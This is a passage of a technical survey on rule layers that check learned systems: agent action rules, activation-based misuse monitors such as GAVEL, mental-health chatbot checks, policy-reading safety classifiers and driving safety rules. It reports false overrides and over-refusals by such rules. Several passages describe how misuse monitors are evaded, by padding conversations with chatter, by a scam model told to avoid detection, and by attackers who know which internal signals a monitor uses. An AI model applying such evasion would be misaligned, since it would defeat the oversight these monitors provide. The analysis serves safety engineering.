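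Before MetaAct uses a rule, it replays recorded runs to see which actions the rule would have blocked. The rule has to block at least one action in 30 percent of the failed runs for that type of task. It may block at most 10 percent of actions in successful runs and at most 15 percent of useful actions in a wider set of runs. This test removes many bad rules. On held-out data, accepted rules harmfully blocked correct actions in 6.5 percent of cases, compared with 23.1 percent for rejected rules.

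Zhao and colleagues report that enforcing rules with MetaAct cut the share of runs with a violation from 70 percent to zero in ScienceWorld and from 40 to 1 percent in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Average task scores rose by 10.1 and 8.0 points. Adding the same rules to the agent's instructions instead left violations at 70 and 39 percent, which is good evidence that enforcing a rule works better than stating it. The fall in violations shows less about how much the rules cover, because they counted violations with the same rules that MetaAct enforces. The higher scores are stronger evidence that the rules helped.

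MetaAct can express only failures that fit one of its six templates. None of the templates compares a measurement with a limit, so MetaAct could not express TurtleBot's obstacle rule or a rule requiring a manager's approval for payments above a certain amount.

Adding rule templates does not necessarily cover more task types. Seven of ten rejected rules were meant to describe an agent leaving the place where it needed to work, so Zhao and colleagues added a fourth template for this. Of 16 task types, 8, 9 and 10 had an accepted rule in three trials before the change, compared with 8, 9 and 9 after it. The more common problem was that the language model described a failure correctly in words but filled in a template that blocked nothing in the failed runs.

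### Free code and the choice of predicates

Hand-written code is not limited to a fixed set of rule types. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote checks in Python for the same airline benchmark that Yu and colleagues used. Each check reads the booking database and either allows a proposed change or rejects it with a reason. Four checks raised the success rate of GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, from 29.6 to 42.0 percent. With the newer GPT-5.2, the checks still fired in 43 of 250 runs, and success rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent.

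Reddy and colleagues also compared the rejected actions with the correct solution to each task. They did this for the four checks and a fifth that they had left out of the main test, the one on basic-economy tickets:

| Check | Times it fired | False overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Is the booking eligible for cancellation? | 161 | 0 |
| Has the agent read the record it wants to change? | 90 | 20 |
| Does the change respect the baggage allowance? | 42 | 40 |
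| Does the change respect the basic-economy rules? | 18 | 3 |
| Does the number of passengers stay the same? | 9 | 0 |

All five checks are easy to describe in a sentence, but one was almost always right to fire, while the baggage check wrongly blocked 40 of 42 changes. A reader could not have predicted this from the baggage check's description. An overall success rate would not have revealed it either, since the cancellation check produced most of the gain.

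These approaches differ mainly in where their predicates come from. With MetaAct's menu, a reader has to learn only six templates, and a program can test every rule by replay. Even so, one task type accumulated 17 rules, and three attempts to generate rules from the same evidence chose the same templates for only 2 of 20 task types. The versions agreed on 86 percent of individual decisions, but a reader who had learned one might have to learn the next from scratch.

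A small language with a closed vocabulary, like Yu and colleagues', can cover only what its programmers have provided predicates for. AgentSpec's vocabulary is open, so, like free code, it can cover nearly anything that Python can test. Its rules all have the same visible structure, which makes it easier to see when a rule acts and what it does. But a reader has to read the same kind of code that Reddy and colleagues wrote to know exactly which cases a predicate covers. No experiment has compared a menu, a small language and free code on the same dangers with the same readers.

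The nearest comparison comes from Zhao and colleagues, who also tested AgentSpec with machine-written rules. It succeeded on 34 percent of household tasks, compared with 80 to 85 percent for simple agents without rules, and completed none of the WebShop tasks. This is strong evidence that unchecked machine-written rules can cause many false overrides, but weak evidence for menus, because MetaAct's rules had passed a replay test and AgentSpec's had not. MetaAct also produced no rules on the household tasks.

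Accepted rules can still block too many actions when used together. When Zhao and colleagues combined about 33 rules with overlapping subjects, the share of blocked actions rose from 35 to 51 percent. In more than a third of the runs, the combined rules blocked over half of the actions.

### Dangers that the benchmarks leave out

A failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs has about a 3 percent chance of appearing in a random sample of 291, the number Ma and colleagues used. Benchmarks address this by deliberately including many dangerous tasks, but they contain only dangers that someone has already thought of. A benchmark also can't test a rule if the agent never attempts the forbidden action. Wang and colleagues' programming agent refused all 30 instructions to delete sensitive files, so those instructions didn't test the rule against deleting them.

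Like the hybrid systems for tabular data, the methods that learn rules for agents favour rules that catch common failures. MetaAct normally rejects a rule that would have acted in fewer than 30 percent of the failed runs for its type of task. AutoSpec's F1 score gives every missed run the same weight, whether the agent broke a cup or started a fire. An engineer can write a rule for a rare disaster by hand, but replaying ordinary runs can only reveal the rule's false overrides and can't confirm that it would work in the disaster.

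Many recordings also lack the information that more expressive rules need. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) presents five general rules written in a temporal logic, a language that can refer to earlier events. The rules require prior approval for actions such as deleting data, making a payment or sending information outside the organisation. On recorded runs from two benchmarks, the rules flagged 70 percent of successful attacks in one and 72 percent of attack sequences in the other. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29 percent).

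The recordings in the benchmark with the harmless runs contained no approvals, so the rule "flag a payment without prior approval" flagged every payment. On banking tasks, the rules flagged 97 percent of successful attacks and 79 percent of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have given the same results. The recordings also had no timestamps, so the team could not test a rule that accepts an approval only if it is less than a day old.

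## Rules whose terms are themselves learned

AgentSpec and AutoSpec build their rules from conditions that ordinary program code can test, such as whether a command deletes a file. Many dangers have no such simple test. A computer receives a camera image as millions of brightness values, and nobody can write a short, readable rule over those values that picks out a stop sign. Similarly, a rule that searches text for the word "threat" will fire on a discussion of climate policy and miss the sentence "it would be a shame if something happened to your shop".

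An engineer can keep a rule short by using a predicate such as "the message contains a threat" and having a second model determine whether the predicate is true. The rule can then refer to almost anything a model can learn to recognise. But to know when the rule will fire, a reader also has to predict the second model's output. Rules that correct object detectors in cars have the same problem.

### Named elements in a language model's activity

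A language model computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to recognise what a model is doing from these activations. They defined 23 "cognitive elements" for the detectors to find. These include instructions to the user, such as to click a link or send money; behaviours, such as making a threat or posing as a human; and topics, such as taxation.

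They built the detectors in four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 wrote about 300 short texts for each element, such as threatening sentences.
2. The researchers gave each text to the model they wanted to monitor and told it to revise the text while thinking about the element.
3. They recorded the activations in the model's middle and later layers as it wrote.
4. They trained one small network on all the recordings, so that it outputs a probability for each of the 23 elements at any point in a conversation.

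An element counts as present once its probability has passed a threshold. Rules combine the elements with "and", "or" and "not". The rule for phishing, in which a message lures someone into giving up information, is

create content AND (click OR provide OR personal information)

The rule for a fake tax collector is even shorter: threaten AND taxation. When a rule fires, the system can stop the model, replace its output with a prepared reply or change its activations. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested only whether the rules fired correctly.

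These rules are easy to read, but a reader could still misjudge them. In most of the experiments, once an element appears, it counts as present for the rest of the conversation, so the phishing rule fires if a model writes a report and asks for personal details ten messages later. A reader might instead take the rule's "and" to mean "in the same message". The paper also gives two slightly different versions of the phishing rule. The logical formula has "provide", while the version meant for people has "grant", a separate element for giving permissions.

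### What the GAVEL rules caught

For each of nine kinds of misuse, GPT-4.1 wrote 150 conversations that showed the misuse and 500 harmless ones on related subjects. The harmless conversations for racism, for example, included questions about the history and culture of ethnic groups. Rozenfeld and colleagues used 50 misuse conversations of each kind to set thresholds. On the open-weight model Mistral-7B, the rules detected between 86 and 100 percent of the misuse conversations, depending on the kind, and raised false alarms on at most 4 percent of the related harmless ones.

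The closest comparison is with a classifier that also reads activations but learns each kind of misuse as a whole:

| Measure | GAVEL | Broad activation classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average of detection rate and share of harmless conversations passed | 96% | 92% |
| False alarms on related harmless conversations, average | 1% or less | 7% |
| False alarms on harmless conversations related to phishing | 0% | 35% |
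| False alarms on UltraChat, a set of general conversations | 8.8% | 3% |
| False alarms on DialogSum, a set of everyday dialogues | 0.8% | 0% |

GAVEL was much better at telling misuse from harmless talk about the same subject, which was its main purpose. On general conversations, however, the broad classifier raised fewer false alarms. GAVEL's false alarm rate of 8.8 percent means it would wrongly interrupt about one conversation in eleven, which most services would find unacceptable. Ordinary moderation tools tended to miss misuse instead. OpenAI's tool raised almost no false alarms but detected none of the scam conversations, though scams may lie outside the categories it was built for.

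Rozenfeld and colleagues also had GPT-4 look for misuse in the text of the conversations, with and without the definitions behind GAVEL's rules. On plain text, it did about as well as GAVEL. On election propaganda, the definitions raised its detection rate from 66 to 85 percent but also raised its false alarm rate from 0 to 30 percent. GAVEL's rule for this category is "create content AND electoral politics", which a neutral article about an election would also satisfy, so GPT-4 may have applied the definition correctly. GAVEL raised false alarms on only 1 percent of these conversations, so its detectors may respond to some difference that the rule does not mention. If so, nobody could have predicted from the rule's wording that it would be this accurate.

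Reading activations helped most when the researchers padded the conversations with harmless chatter to hide the misuse. GPT-4 then detected between 0 and 55 percent of the misuse, while GAVEL still detected at least 86 percent. GAVEL was weaker in one other test, where the model writing the scam was told to avoid detection. Its tax rule caught 71 percent of those cases, compared with 91 percent for GPT-4 with the definitions. The study did not test attackers who search for ways to run a scam without activating the elements.

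GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the test conversations, so the test may have been easier than real use. On other researchers' data, with elements and rules that a language model had generated, detection ranged from 76 percent for phishing to 98 percent for homophobia. The paper gives no false-alarm rates for this test.

### Rules over features that already exist

An engineer can look for useful signals among those that other researchers have already found inside a model, rather than train new detectors. A transcoder rewrites a model's activations as a combination of features, many of which each respond to a single concept. *Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses a published transcoder with 163,840 features, and its six rules use only 15 of them. Four rules cover kinds of harm, and the other two cover requests for the text of books or songs.

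A rule fires when enough of its features have reached their thresholds at some point in the response. This makes it an n-of-m rule, like those that Alexander and Mozer extracted from neural networks. The counting is easy to follow, but the choice of features and thresholds is harder to follow because it came from a search over activations on harmful and harmless prompts. A rule called "cybercrime" therefore uses the features that best separated cybercrime prompts from harmless ones, regardless of what each feature represents.

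Zhang and colleagues measured how often each rule fires on prompts from a benchmark of harmful requests and on XSTest, a set of safe requests that can look dangerous:

| Rule | Fires on its own category | Highest rate on another category | Fires on safe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 89% | 27% (illegal activity) | 2% |
| Misinformation | 61% | 19% (other harm) | 1% |
| Chemical and biological | 58% | 5% (cybercrime) | 3% |
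| Illegal activity | 52% | 36% (cybercrime) | 3% |

The rules' names are at best a rough guide to what they fire on. The illegal-activity rule fires on only about half of illegal-activity prompts. With a similar tool on another model, the rule of the same name fired more often on chemical and biological prompts than on its own category.

These rates are available because each rule is easy to test alone. A rule depends only on the highest value each of its features reaches, and the system holds back the response until it is complete. A single run with all the rules switched off is therefore enough to determine which responses any rule or combination of rules would have refused. For the six rules, the results calculated this way were within one percentage point of the results from running them.

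By itself, the cybercrime rule cut the share of cybercrime prompts that produced a harmful response from 46.5 to 1.0 percent. False refusals on XSTest rose from 0.8 to 2.7 percent. The book and song rules each fired on at least 92 percent of requests for their own kind of text and at most 2 percent of requests for the other kind. The transcoder's book rule also added 7 percentage points to false refusals. An operator who doesn't need it can turn it off without causing new refusals, because every rule can only refuse or stop a response and none can cancel another.

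Zhang and colleagues tested only single requests, not longer conversations. They also acknowledge that an attacker who knows which signals the system uses can write prompts to evade them.

### Sixteen facts about a conversation

Detectors can also be questions that a language model answers. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, used this approach to check replies from mental-health chatbots. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology corrected and finalised four rules that the research team had drafted from published guidelines:

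- If the user's message signals a crisis, or the conversation is about self-harm, the reply must contain one of the US emergency numbers 988 and 911.
- If the user's distress or impairment is moderate or worse, the reply must suggest a licensed professional.
- The reply must not name a medication and give a dose or instructions for taking it.
- In conversations about self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not give a numeric target or affirm the behaviour.

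If a reply breaks only the second rule, the system keeps it and adds a line suggesting professional help. If it breaks any other rule, the system replaces it with a prepared message.

The rules use sixteen facts, such as "the reply names a medication". A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, determines fifteen of them, and a text search for 988 and 911 determines the other. Ordinary code then applies the rules, so anyone with the sixteen facts can recompute the verdict by hand. When the model cannot determine a fact, the system assumes the most cautious value, for example by treating a possible crisis as a real one.

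Each fact has only a few possible values, so a computer could check all 393,216 valid combinations. The check confirmed that the rules always produce exactly one verdict and that each rule can fire. Such checks show that the rules work as written when the facts are right.

### The same model as a judge

Lyu and colleagues also gave the full text of the rules to the same language model and asked it to judge the replies directly. The two methods reached the same verdict on only 104 of 294 conversations (35 percent):

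| Measure | Rules over extracted facts | Same model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Demanded a crisis number from a reply that already had one | 0 of 65 | 55 of 65 |
| False crisis alarms | 39 of 81 | 23 of 81 |
| Missed replies that lacked a required crisis number | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Blocked replies in conversations selected as harmless | 22 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

The first row shows why separating the facts from the rule can help. When the model extracted the facts, it also answered the question about crisis numbers, before the text search replaced its answer. In 54 of those 55 cases, it correctly answered that the reply contained a recognised number, but it misapplied the rule when acting as a judge. The comparison isn't quite even, because the text search makes this error impossible for the other method, and the judge did not receive the search result.

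The judge also applied the fourth rule far too often. Of 20 sampled replies that it had flagged, 19 contained neither a numeric target nor an affirmation. But the judge did much better than the extracted facts on false crisis alarms and harmless conversations. Readable rules with poor facts can therefore cause more false overrides than a judgement that nobody can inspect.

A revision of the rules shows how much the outcomes depend on the facts. The clinicians narrowed the definition of acute distress, among other changes, and the research team reworded the questions to the model. Afterward, the share of blocked replies on 500 borderline health prompts rose from 6 to 16 percent. When Lyu and colleagues applied the new rules to the old facts, only one of the 500 outcomes changed. Most of the increase came from the new wording. In 56 conversations, the model could no longer determine whether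 the user was in acute distress, so the system assumed a crisis and blocked the reply.

Someone comparing the old and new rules would have expected almost no change on these prompts. But Lyu and colleagues used the recorded facts to find the cause and test alternatives without rerunning the model. If unknown facts had never triggered a rule, the system would have blocked 24 replies instead of 80. If every unknown fact had led to human review, people would have had to review 431 of the 500 conversations. The clinicians saw these trade-offs and kept the cautious setting.

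Lyu and colleagues say the system is "not ready for deployment to users". It left only 56 of the 500 replies unchanged, mostly because it added a referral whenever the model could not grade the user's distress or impairment. They had no clinician labels for the individual facts, so they could not tell how often the model extracted them correctly. The rules reflect the judgement of two clinicians and apply to one message and reply at a time. Nobody tested the prepared messages, or whether the recorded facts help an independent auditor find and correct errors.

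### Policies that a model reads and applies

A direct judge gives rule writers the widest vocabulary, because a written policy can use any concept that has a name. In October 2025, OpenAI released two models for this purpose, called gpt-oss-safeguard. A developer supplies a policy and a piece of text, and the model labels the text and writes out its reasoning. The developer can change the policy by editing it, without retraining the model. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* added ready-made policies on teen safety.

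OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the models applied several policies at once. The larger model labelled 46.3 percent of texts correctly under every policy, compared with 43.2 percent for gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model. This measure is strict, since a model that is right 90 percent of the time on each of seven independent policies would get all seven right only 48 percent of the time.

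OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can outperform a model that works directly from the policy. Using a readable policy can therefore reduce accuracy somewhat where such examples exist. Readers also cannot rely entirely on the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI says may include statements that do not reflect the policy. By contrast, the sixteen facts in the mental-health system fully determine its verdict.

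OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends policies of 400 to 600 tokens, roughly a page of text, though it says policies of about 10,000 tokens can still give reasonable results. It advises policy writers to avoid words such as "generally" and "usually" and to specify which policy wins in a conflict. It also says that adding more policies causes "small but meaningful" losses of accuracy. The guide gives no measurements to support these claims. Its own sample policy defines spam partly as "low-value promotional content", which shows how hard it is to avoid vague terms.

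### Length, detail and wording

Later studies suggest that the content of a policy matters more than its length. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tested a filter that stops programming assistants from leaking sensitive data. The filter's model raised false alarms in 1.6 percent of harmless cases without a policy, and in 13.8 percent when given irrelevant text about as long as the policy. The filter was 6.1 percentage points more accurate with a policy in ordinary prose than with a more structured version. However, two models of the same size differed by 25.6 points in accuracy with the same policy, so the filter's behavior depended on the model as well as the policy's text.

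More detail in a policy can help, but only up to a point. *PL-Guard* (2026) describes a system that applies logical rules to predicates, and compares four versions of a policy with increasing detail. The second most detailed version allowed 0.5 percent of unsafe requests, compared with 2.0 percent for the shortest, and refused 14.4 percent of safe requests, compared with 16.4 percent. The most detailed version brought no further improvement and ran more slowly.

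Long policies are difficult for small models partly because many rules apply at once. In *SafePyramid* (2026), the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 23.6 percent when applying a whole policy and 52.4 percent when given the rules one at a time. The best model in the test, GPT-5.5, improved only from 54.2 to 55.5 percent. Splitting a policy into separate questions, as Lyu and colleagues did, may therefore help small models more than large ones.

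If a policy is vague, the model can ignore most of it. *CoPE* (2025) gives the example of a policy against "offensive content about protected groups". A model can do well on this policy by relying on general cultural ideas about what is offensive instead of the text. To find such wording, the researchers had a language model rephrase a policy and then compared the labels that the two versions produced. Where the labels differed, they looked for an ambiguous term and clarified it.

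Rephrasing an instruction can change results greatly, at least for small models. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that a reworded instruction cut the false-alarm rate of Llama-3.1-8B on safe requests from 97 to 49 percent, while the rate for Qwen2.5-7B rose only from 21 to 24 percent. In one case in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a version of Claude Haiku changed its verdict from unsafe to safe when "must not" became "is prohibited from", which means the same to a human reader. The same paper notes that a changed verdict can also be correct, as when a borderline marketing email fails a strict policy and passes a lenient one.

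*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) provides some evidence of stability, since 95 to 96 percent of decisions stayed the same when the researchers changed how detailed the instructions were. This could mean that a short description was enough for the models to apply the policy well, or that they made little use of the details. The second explanation is consistent with the models' own explanations, which cited only a small part of the policy.

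*LPG* (2026) reports a test that can separate these explanations. The researchers took texts that broke a policy and deleted the clause each one had broken, so that the correct verdict became "safe". The general model Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to safe in 64 percent of cases, or 82 percent when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model designed to apply policies, did so in only 36 percent, although it was the most accurate of the three with the full policy. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model follows the text. If an engineer deleted a clause to permit something, DynaGuard-8B would usually still forbid it.

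*Case as Judge* (2026) compares each new text with stored examples, and those that are similar enough vote on the label. It uses no policy wording when it decides. An engineer changes the policy by relabeling examples. Each vote is easy to inspect, but the measure of similarity is itself learned.

### Whether the opacity has only moved

Critics can object that learned terms make a rule look simpler than it is. "Threaten AND taxation" is readable only because a neural network has taken over the difficult part, and the reader knows as little about that network as about the one it monitors. The errors also accumulate. Suppose a rule needs three facts to be true, and a detector recognises each true fact 95 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the rule fires in

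0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

or about 86 percent of the cases it should catch. With ten facts, this falls to about 60 percent. For a three-fact rule to catch 95 percent of cases, each detector would have to catch about 98.3 percent.

Independence matters less than one might expect in the three-fact example. If the detectors never fail on the same case, the rule catches 85 percent, and if they always fail together, it catches 95 percent. The way the rule combines its terms matters more. If each detector also reports a false fact as true 5 percent of the time, the results are:

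| Rule | Actual situation | Chance that the rule fires |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B AND C | all three true | 86% |
| A AND B AND C | two true, one false | 4.5% |
| A AND B AND C | all three false | about 0.01% |
| A OR B OR C | one true, two false | 95% |
| A OR B OR C | all three false | 14% |

Joining facts with "and" misses some real cases but almost eliminates false alarms when none of the facts is true. This helps to explain why GAVEL's rules, most of which join a topic or task to a behaviour, raised so few false alarms on harmless conversations about the same topics. "Or" catches more real cases but raises more false alarms. "Not" adds another risk, because a rule that fires when a reply has no crisis number will cause a false override if the detector overlooks the number.

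Long conversations add to the problem because a detector has more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly reports an element in one of every 1,000 short passages, and the element counts as present from then on, a 200-passage conversation has about an 18 percent chance of containing a false report. This may have contributed to GAVEL's false alarms on general conversations.

Engineers can adjust the sensitivity of such rules, but this may change what the rule's words mean. Rozenfeld and colleagues propose scoring an "and" rule by the geometric mean of its terms' probabilities, which for three terms is the cube root of their product. Probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.2 give a score of 0.57, so with a threshold of 0.5 the rule would fire even though one of its required elements is probably absent.

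Even when a rule's terms are learned, people can test and repair each term separately. When a single large classifier misses a scam, its output gives little indication why. When the rule "threaten AND taxation" misses one, an engineer can read the conversation and check whether it contains a threat. If it does, the detector failed and needs better examples. If it doesn't, the rule is too narrow. People also agree more easily on whether a sentence contains a threat than on whether a long conversation is a scam, so they can label test cases more reliably.

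The mental-health system is the best evidence for this response, because its designers traced a sharp rise in blocked replies to particular questions. Fixing such an error is harder than finding it, though, because all the questions go to the model in one request, and rewording one could affect the answers to others. GAVEL has a similar limitation, because one network detects all 23 elements. An engineer can combine existing elements into a new rule without retraining, but adding or repairing an element means retraining the network and rechecking the other elements. Even a successful repair can have side effects on other rules that use the same element, and four of GAVEL's nine rules use "create content".

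Testing a term also requires people to agree on what it means. The two clinicians agreed on whether the crisis rule was relevant to a message in 80 of 94 cases. Some of their disagreements were about whether self-harm includes self-injury without suicidal intent. One clinician settled this question in writing, and the answer became part of the rule. More training data would not have resolved it, because the definition was unclear.

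Sometimes an engineer can replace a learned term with an exact one. When Lyu and colleagues reran the system with random sampling, the text search for 988 and 911 always gave the same result, while the model's answers to other questions changed. But an exact term can be too literal. If a chatbot gives a suicide hotline's name and website but neither number, the search finds nothing and the system blocks the reply.

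## Rule layers on driving systems

The rule "stop at a red light" fails if the network that recognises traffic lights classifies a red light as green. Driving software has the same weakness as the mental-health rules, and its failures have physical consequences. Engineers have added rules to correct a network's output about the road and to check the car's planned path.

### Correcting a traffic-light detector

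Drivers who can't see a traffic light often watch the other cars. Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, wrote this habit as a logic program that looks for contradictions between a network's labels and the behaviour of nearby traffic. One of its rules begins:

```
red_traffic_light(Frame) :-
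    property(intersection, Frame, ...),
    stopped_vehicle_in_front(Frame), ...
```

The symbol ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and", so the light is red if there is an intersection and the vehicle in front has stopped. The dots stand for further details, such as coordinates. Another version of the rule applies when a group of cars drives through the intersection and the car itself is not among them. If the detector's answer differs from the program's, the program's answer replaces it and comes with an explanation.

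The same method can reveal obstacles. If at least two cars change lanes at about the same place within 20 seconds, and no intersection explains it, the program infers that something is blocking the road.

Kimbrell and colleagues tested the traffic-light rules on eight recordings from CARLA, a driving simulator. Accuracy rose by between 5 and 56 percentage points. The published precision and recall also make it possible to calculate how often the light was really red, and how often the system reported red when the car was free to go. These are the results for five of the recordings:

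| Recording | Frames with a red light | Accuracy: detector / with rules | False reds when free to go: detector / with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town 3, 200 cars | 81% | 25.7% / 81.3% | 9% / 30% |
| Town 2, 100 cars | 78% | 24.5% / 66.7% | 9% / 31% |
| Town 3, 100 cars | 56% | 40.8% / 55.0% | 13% / 56% |
| Town 1, 200 cars | 24% | 76.3% / 83.9% | 13% / 13% |
| Town 4, 100 cars | 68% | 35.2% / 40.6% | 8% / 18% |

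The gains are large mainly because the detector was poor. In four of these recordings, it missed about nine in ten red lights. In all three recordings with 100 cars, a program that always output "red" would have been more accurate than the detector and rules combined.

The rules also caused false overrides, shown in the last column. In Town 3 with 100 cars, they raised false reds from 13 to 56 percent of the frames in which the car could have gone. As with the airline agent's baggage check, a reader can't tell this figure from the rule's wording, because it depends on how often cars stop at an intersection for other reasons and how well the networks track them.

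In a second experiment, the rules ran only when the detector's uncertainty score was high. Accuracy rose by 15 to 31 points in four recordings, and the published figures imply no increase in false reds. The detector was better to begin with, so the two experiments are not directly comparable. Still, a rule that runs only in doubtful cases has fewer chances to replace a correct answer. The disadvantage, as with TurtleBot's conservative rule, is that a learned score determines when the rule acts.

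The obstacle rule scored 100 percent in its main test, but every frame contained an obstruction and every recording included a collective lane change, so the test could not reveal false alarms. A harder test used animals that the detector had never seen in training. The detector alone found none of them, but with the rules, which ran only when uncertainty was high, the system found 29 percent in one town and 33 percent in the other, without false alarms. Overall accuracy rose by only two points in each town because animals were rare, so accuracy alone would obscure both the improvement and the many animals the system still missed.

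### A following distance built on stated assumptions

Rules can also limit the car's movement directly. TurtleBot's obstacle rule used a fixed distance of 0.22, which works for a slow robot. A car needs a distance that grows with its own speed and depends on the speed of the car in front.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, derived such a distance at Mobileye, which develops driving systems. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns five common-sense rules into mathematics, including "Do not hit someone from behind" and "Right-of-way is given, not taken".

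The rule about hitting someone from behind assumes a bad but reasonable case. The front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car speeds up throughout its response time and only then starts to brake. The safe distance is the smallest gap that still prevents a collision:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The symbols mean:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
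- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the rear car's greatest possible acceleration during the response time.
- b is the least braking that the rear car will apply afterwards.
- B is the hardest braking that the rear car expects from the front car.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third gives its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last subtracts the distance the front car covers while it stops.

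Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 1 s, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². Then

d = 20 + 1 + 22²/8 − 20²/16 = 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m

At 5 m/s, the same assumptions give about 10.6 m. No single fixed limit would suit both speeds, so the longer formula adds expressive power. The formula is still readable because each term has a physical meaning that an engineer can check.

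The wording of the rule, "keep a safe distance", stays the same when the assumptions change, but the distance at which it acts can change greatly. These results are all for 20 m/s:

| Assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| Original values | 56.5 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 36.3 m |
| Response time of 0.5 s | 40.4 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 61.5 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 81.5 m |

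If an engineer assumes braking of 6 m/s² but a wet road allows only 4 m/s², the rule will accept a 40 m gap that is too short in the worst case. Values can also be too cautious. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car that treats every vehicle ahead as stationary would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They argue that regulators should set the values, because the values determine which mistakes by other drivers a car has to allow for.

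### What the car must do when the gap is too short

When the distance becomes unsafe, RSS requires a "proper response". During the response time, the car may not accelerate at more than a. It must then brake at b or harder until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped, and it may not start moving again while the situation is dangerous. Like one of Katz's blocking scenarios, this response leaves the planner some choice, such as braking harder than b.

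This provably prevents rear-end collisions, because the gap has to pass through the safe distance before the car can hit the one in front. At that moment there is, by definition, just enough room for the proper response, so the car either restores a safe gap or stops in time. The same argument applies the next time the gap becomes too short. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rule for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other. For two cars approaching each other at 20 m/s, the original values, with both cars braking at 4 m/s², give a safe distance of 163 m.

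The definitions also avoid conflicting requirements. Each nearby car sets only an upper limit on acceleration, so obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that if RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached quickly from behind, a driver might have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car in front. Restricting the rules in this way makes them easier to combine but excludes some manoeuvres that could occasionally help.

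RSS guarantees only that the car will not cause an accident, provided that others behave within the assumptions. The car can still be in one, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't prevent one of them from swerving into it. A crash that falls outside the assumptions counts as someone else's responsibility, though the passengers would still want the system to prevent it.

The proof also assumes that the measured speeds and distances are correct. If the sensors measure the front car's speed as 22 m/s when it is actually 20 m/s, the formula gives 51.3 m instead of 56.5 m. If they miss the front car, the rule never applies to it.

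Mobileye therefore treats perception errors separately from errors in deciding what to do. It aims for no accidents caused by decision errors, and it reduces perception errors by building two perception systems, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. If each system missed one critical object in 10,000 and their errors were independent, both would miss the same object once in 100 million cases. Using different sensors makes independence more plausible but does not guarantee it, since an object that is hard for a camera to detect may also be hard for radar or lidar.

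### SafetyNet on the streets of San Francisco

An early road test put a broader set of rules over a learned planner. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, trained a network on 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. The network proposed a trajectory, which is a planned path with a speed at each point, and a "fallback layer" checked it in three ways:

- Physical limits: whether the acceleration, the sharpness of the turns and similar quantities are within bounds.
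- Traffic law: whether the car would run a red light or stop sign, ignore the right of way or leave the drivable surface.
- Collision risk: whether the car would overlap with the predicted positions of others or come too close to them.

If a trajectory failed any check, the system generated alternatives that kept a steady speed, kept a distance or made an emergency stop. It ran the same checks on these and chose the one closest to the network's proposal. The replacement therefore depended on that proposal, as in the wider rule form ⟨P, Q, f⟩ that Ashrov and Katz introduced.

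The simulation compared the same network with and without the fallback layer:

| Events per 1,000 miles | Network alone | With fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Passiveness | 213.9 | 277.0 |

"Passiveness" means that the car was much slower than the human driver in the recording and had fallen behind that driver's position. It rose by 29.5 percent. This is the closest the results come to measuring false overrides, but it is a rough measure because slowing down is sometimes right even where the human did not. Vitelli and colleagues consider the increase necessary to reduce collisions and close calls.

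The 95 percent fall in collisions is strong evidence that a few explicit checks can catch most of a poor planner's dangerous outputs. Without the checks, this planner had a collision about every 11 miles. Many of its mistakes were easy to describe in rules, such as cutting corners or treating a bus as car-sized. The checks kept collisions low even for networks trained on less than 50 hours of driving. A better planner would make fewer such mistakes, and its remaining errors might be harder to describe in rules.

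Vitelli and colleagues also explain a failure that the rules did not prevent. The network had brought the car close to the line dividing it from oncoming traffic, which no rule forbade. An oncoming vehicle then suddenly changed speed, contrary to the prediction, and the fallback trajectory could not keep a comfortable distance from it. The system needed a rule about the dividing line and better allowance for errors in the prediction. The check "do not collide with others" covers only collisions that the prediction module predicts, although it looks complete to a reader.

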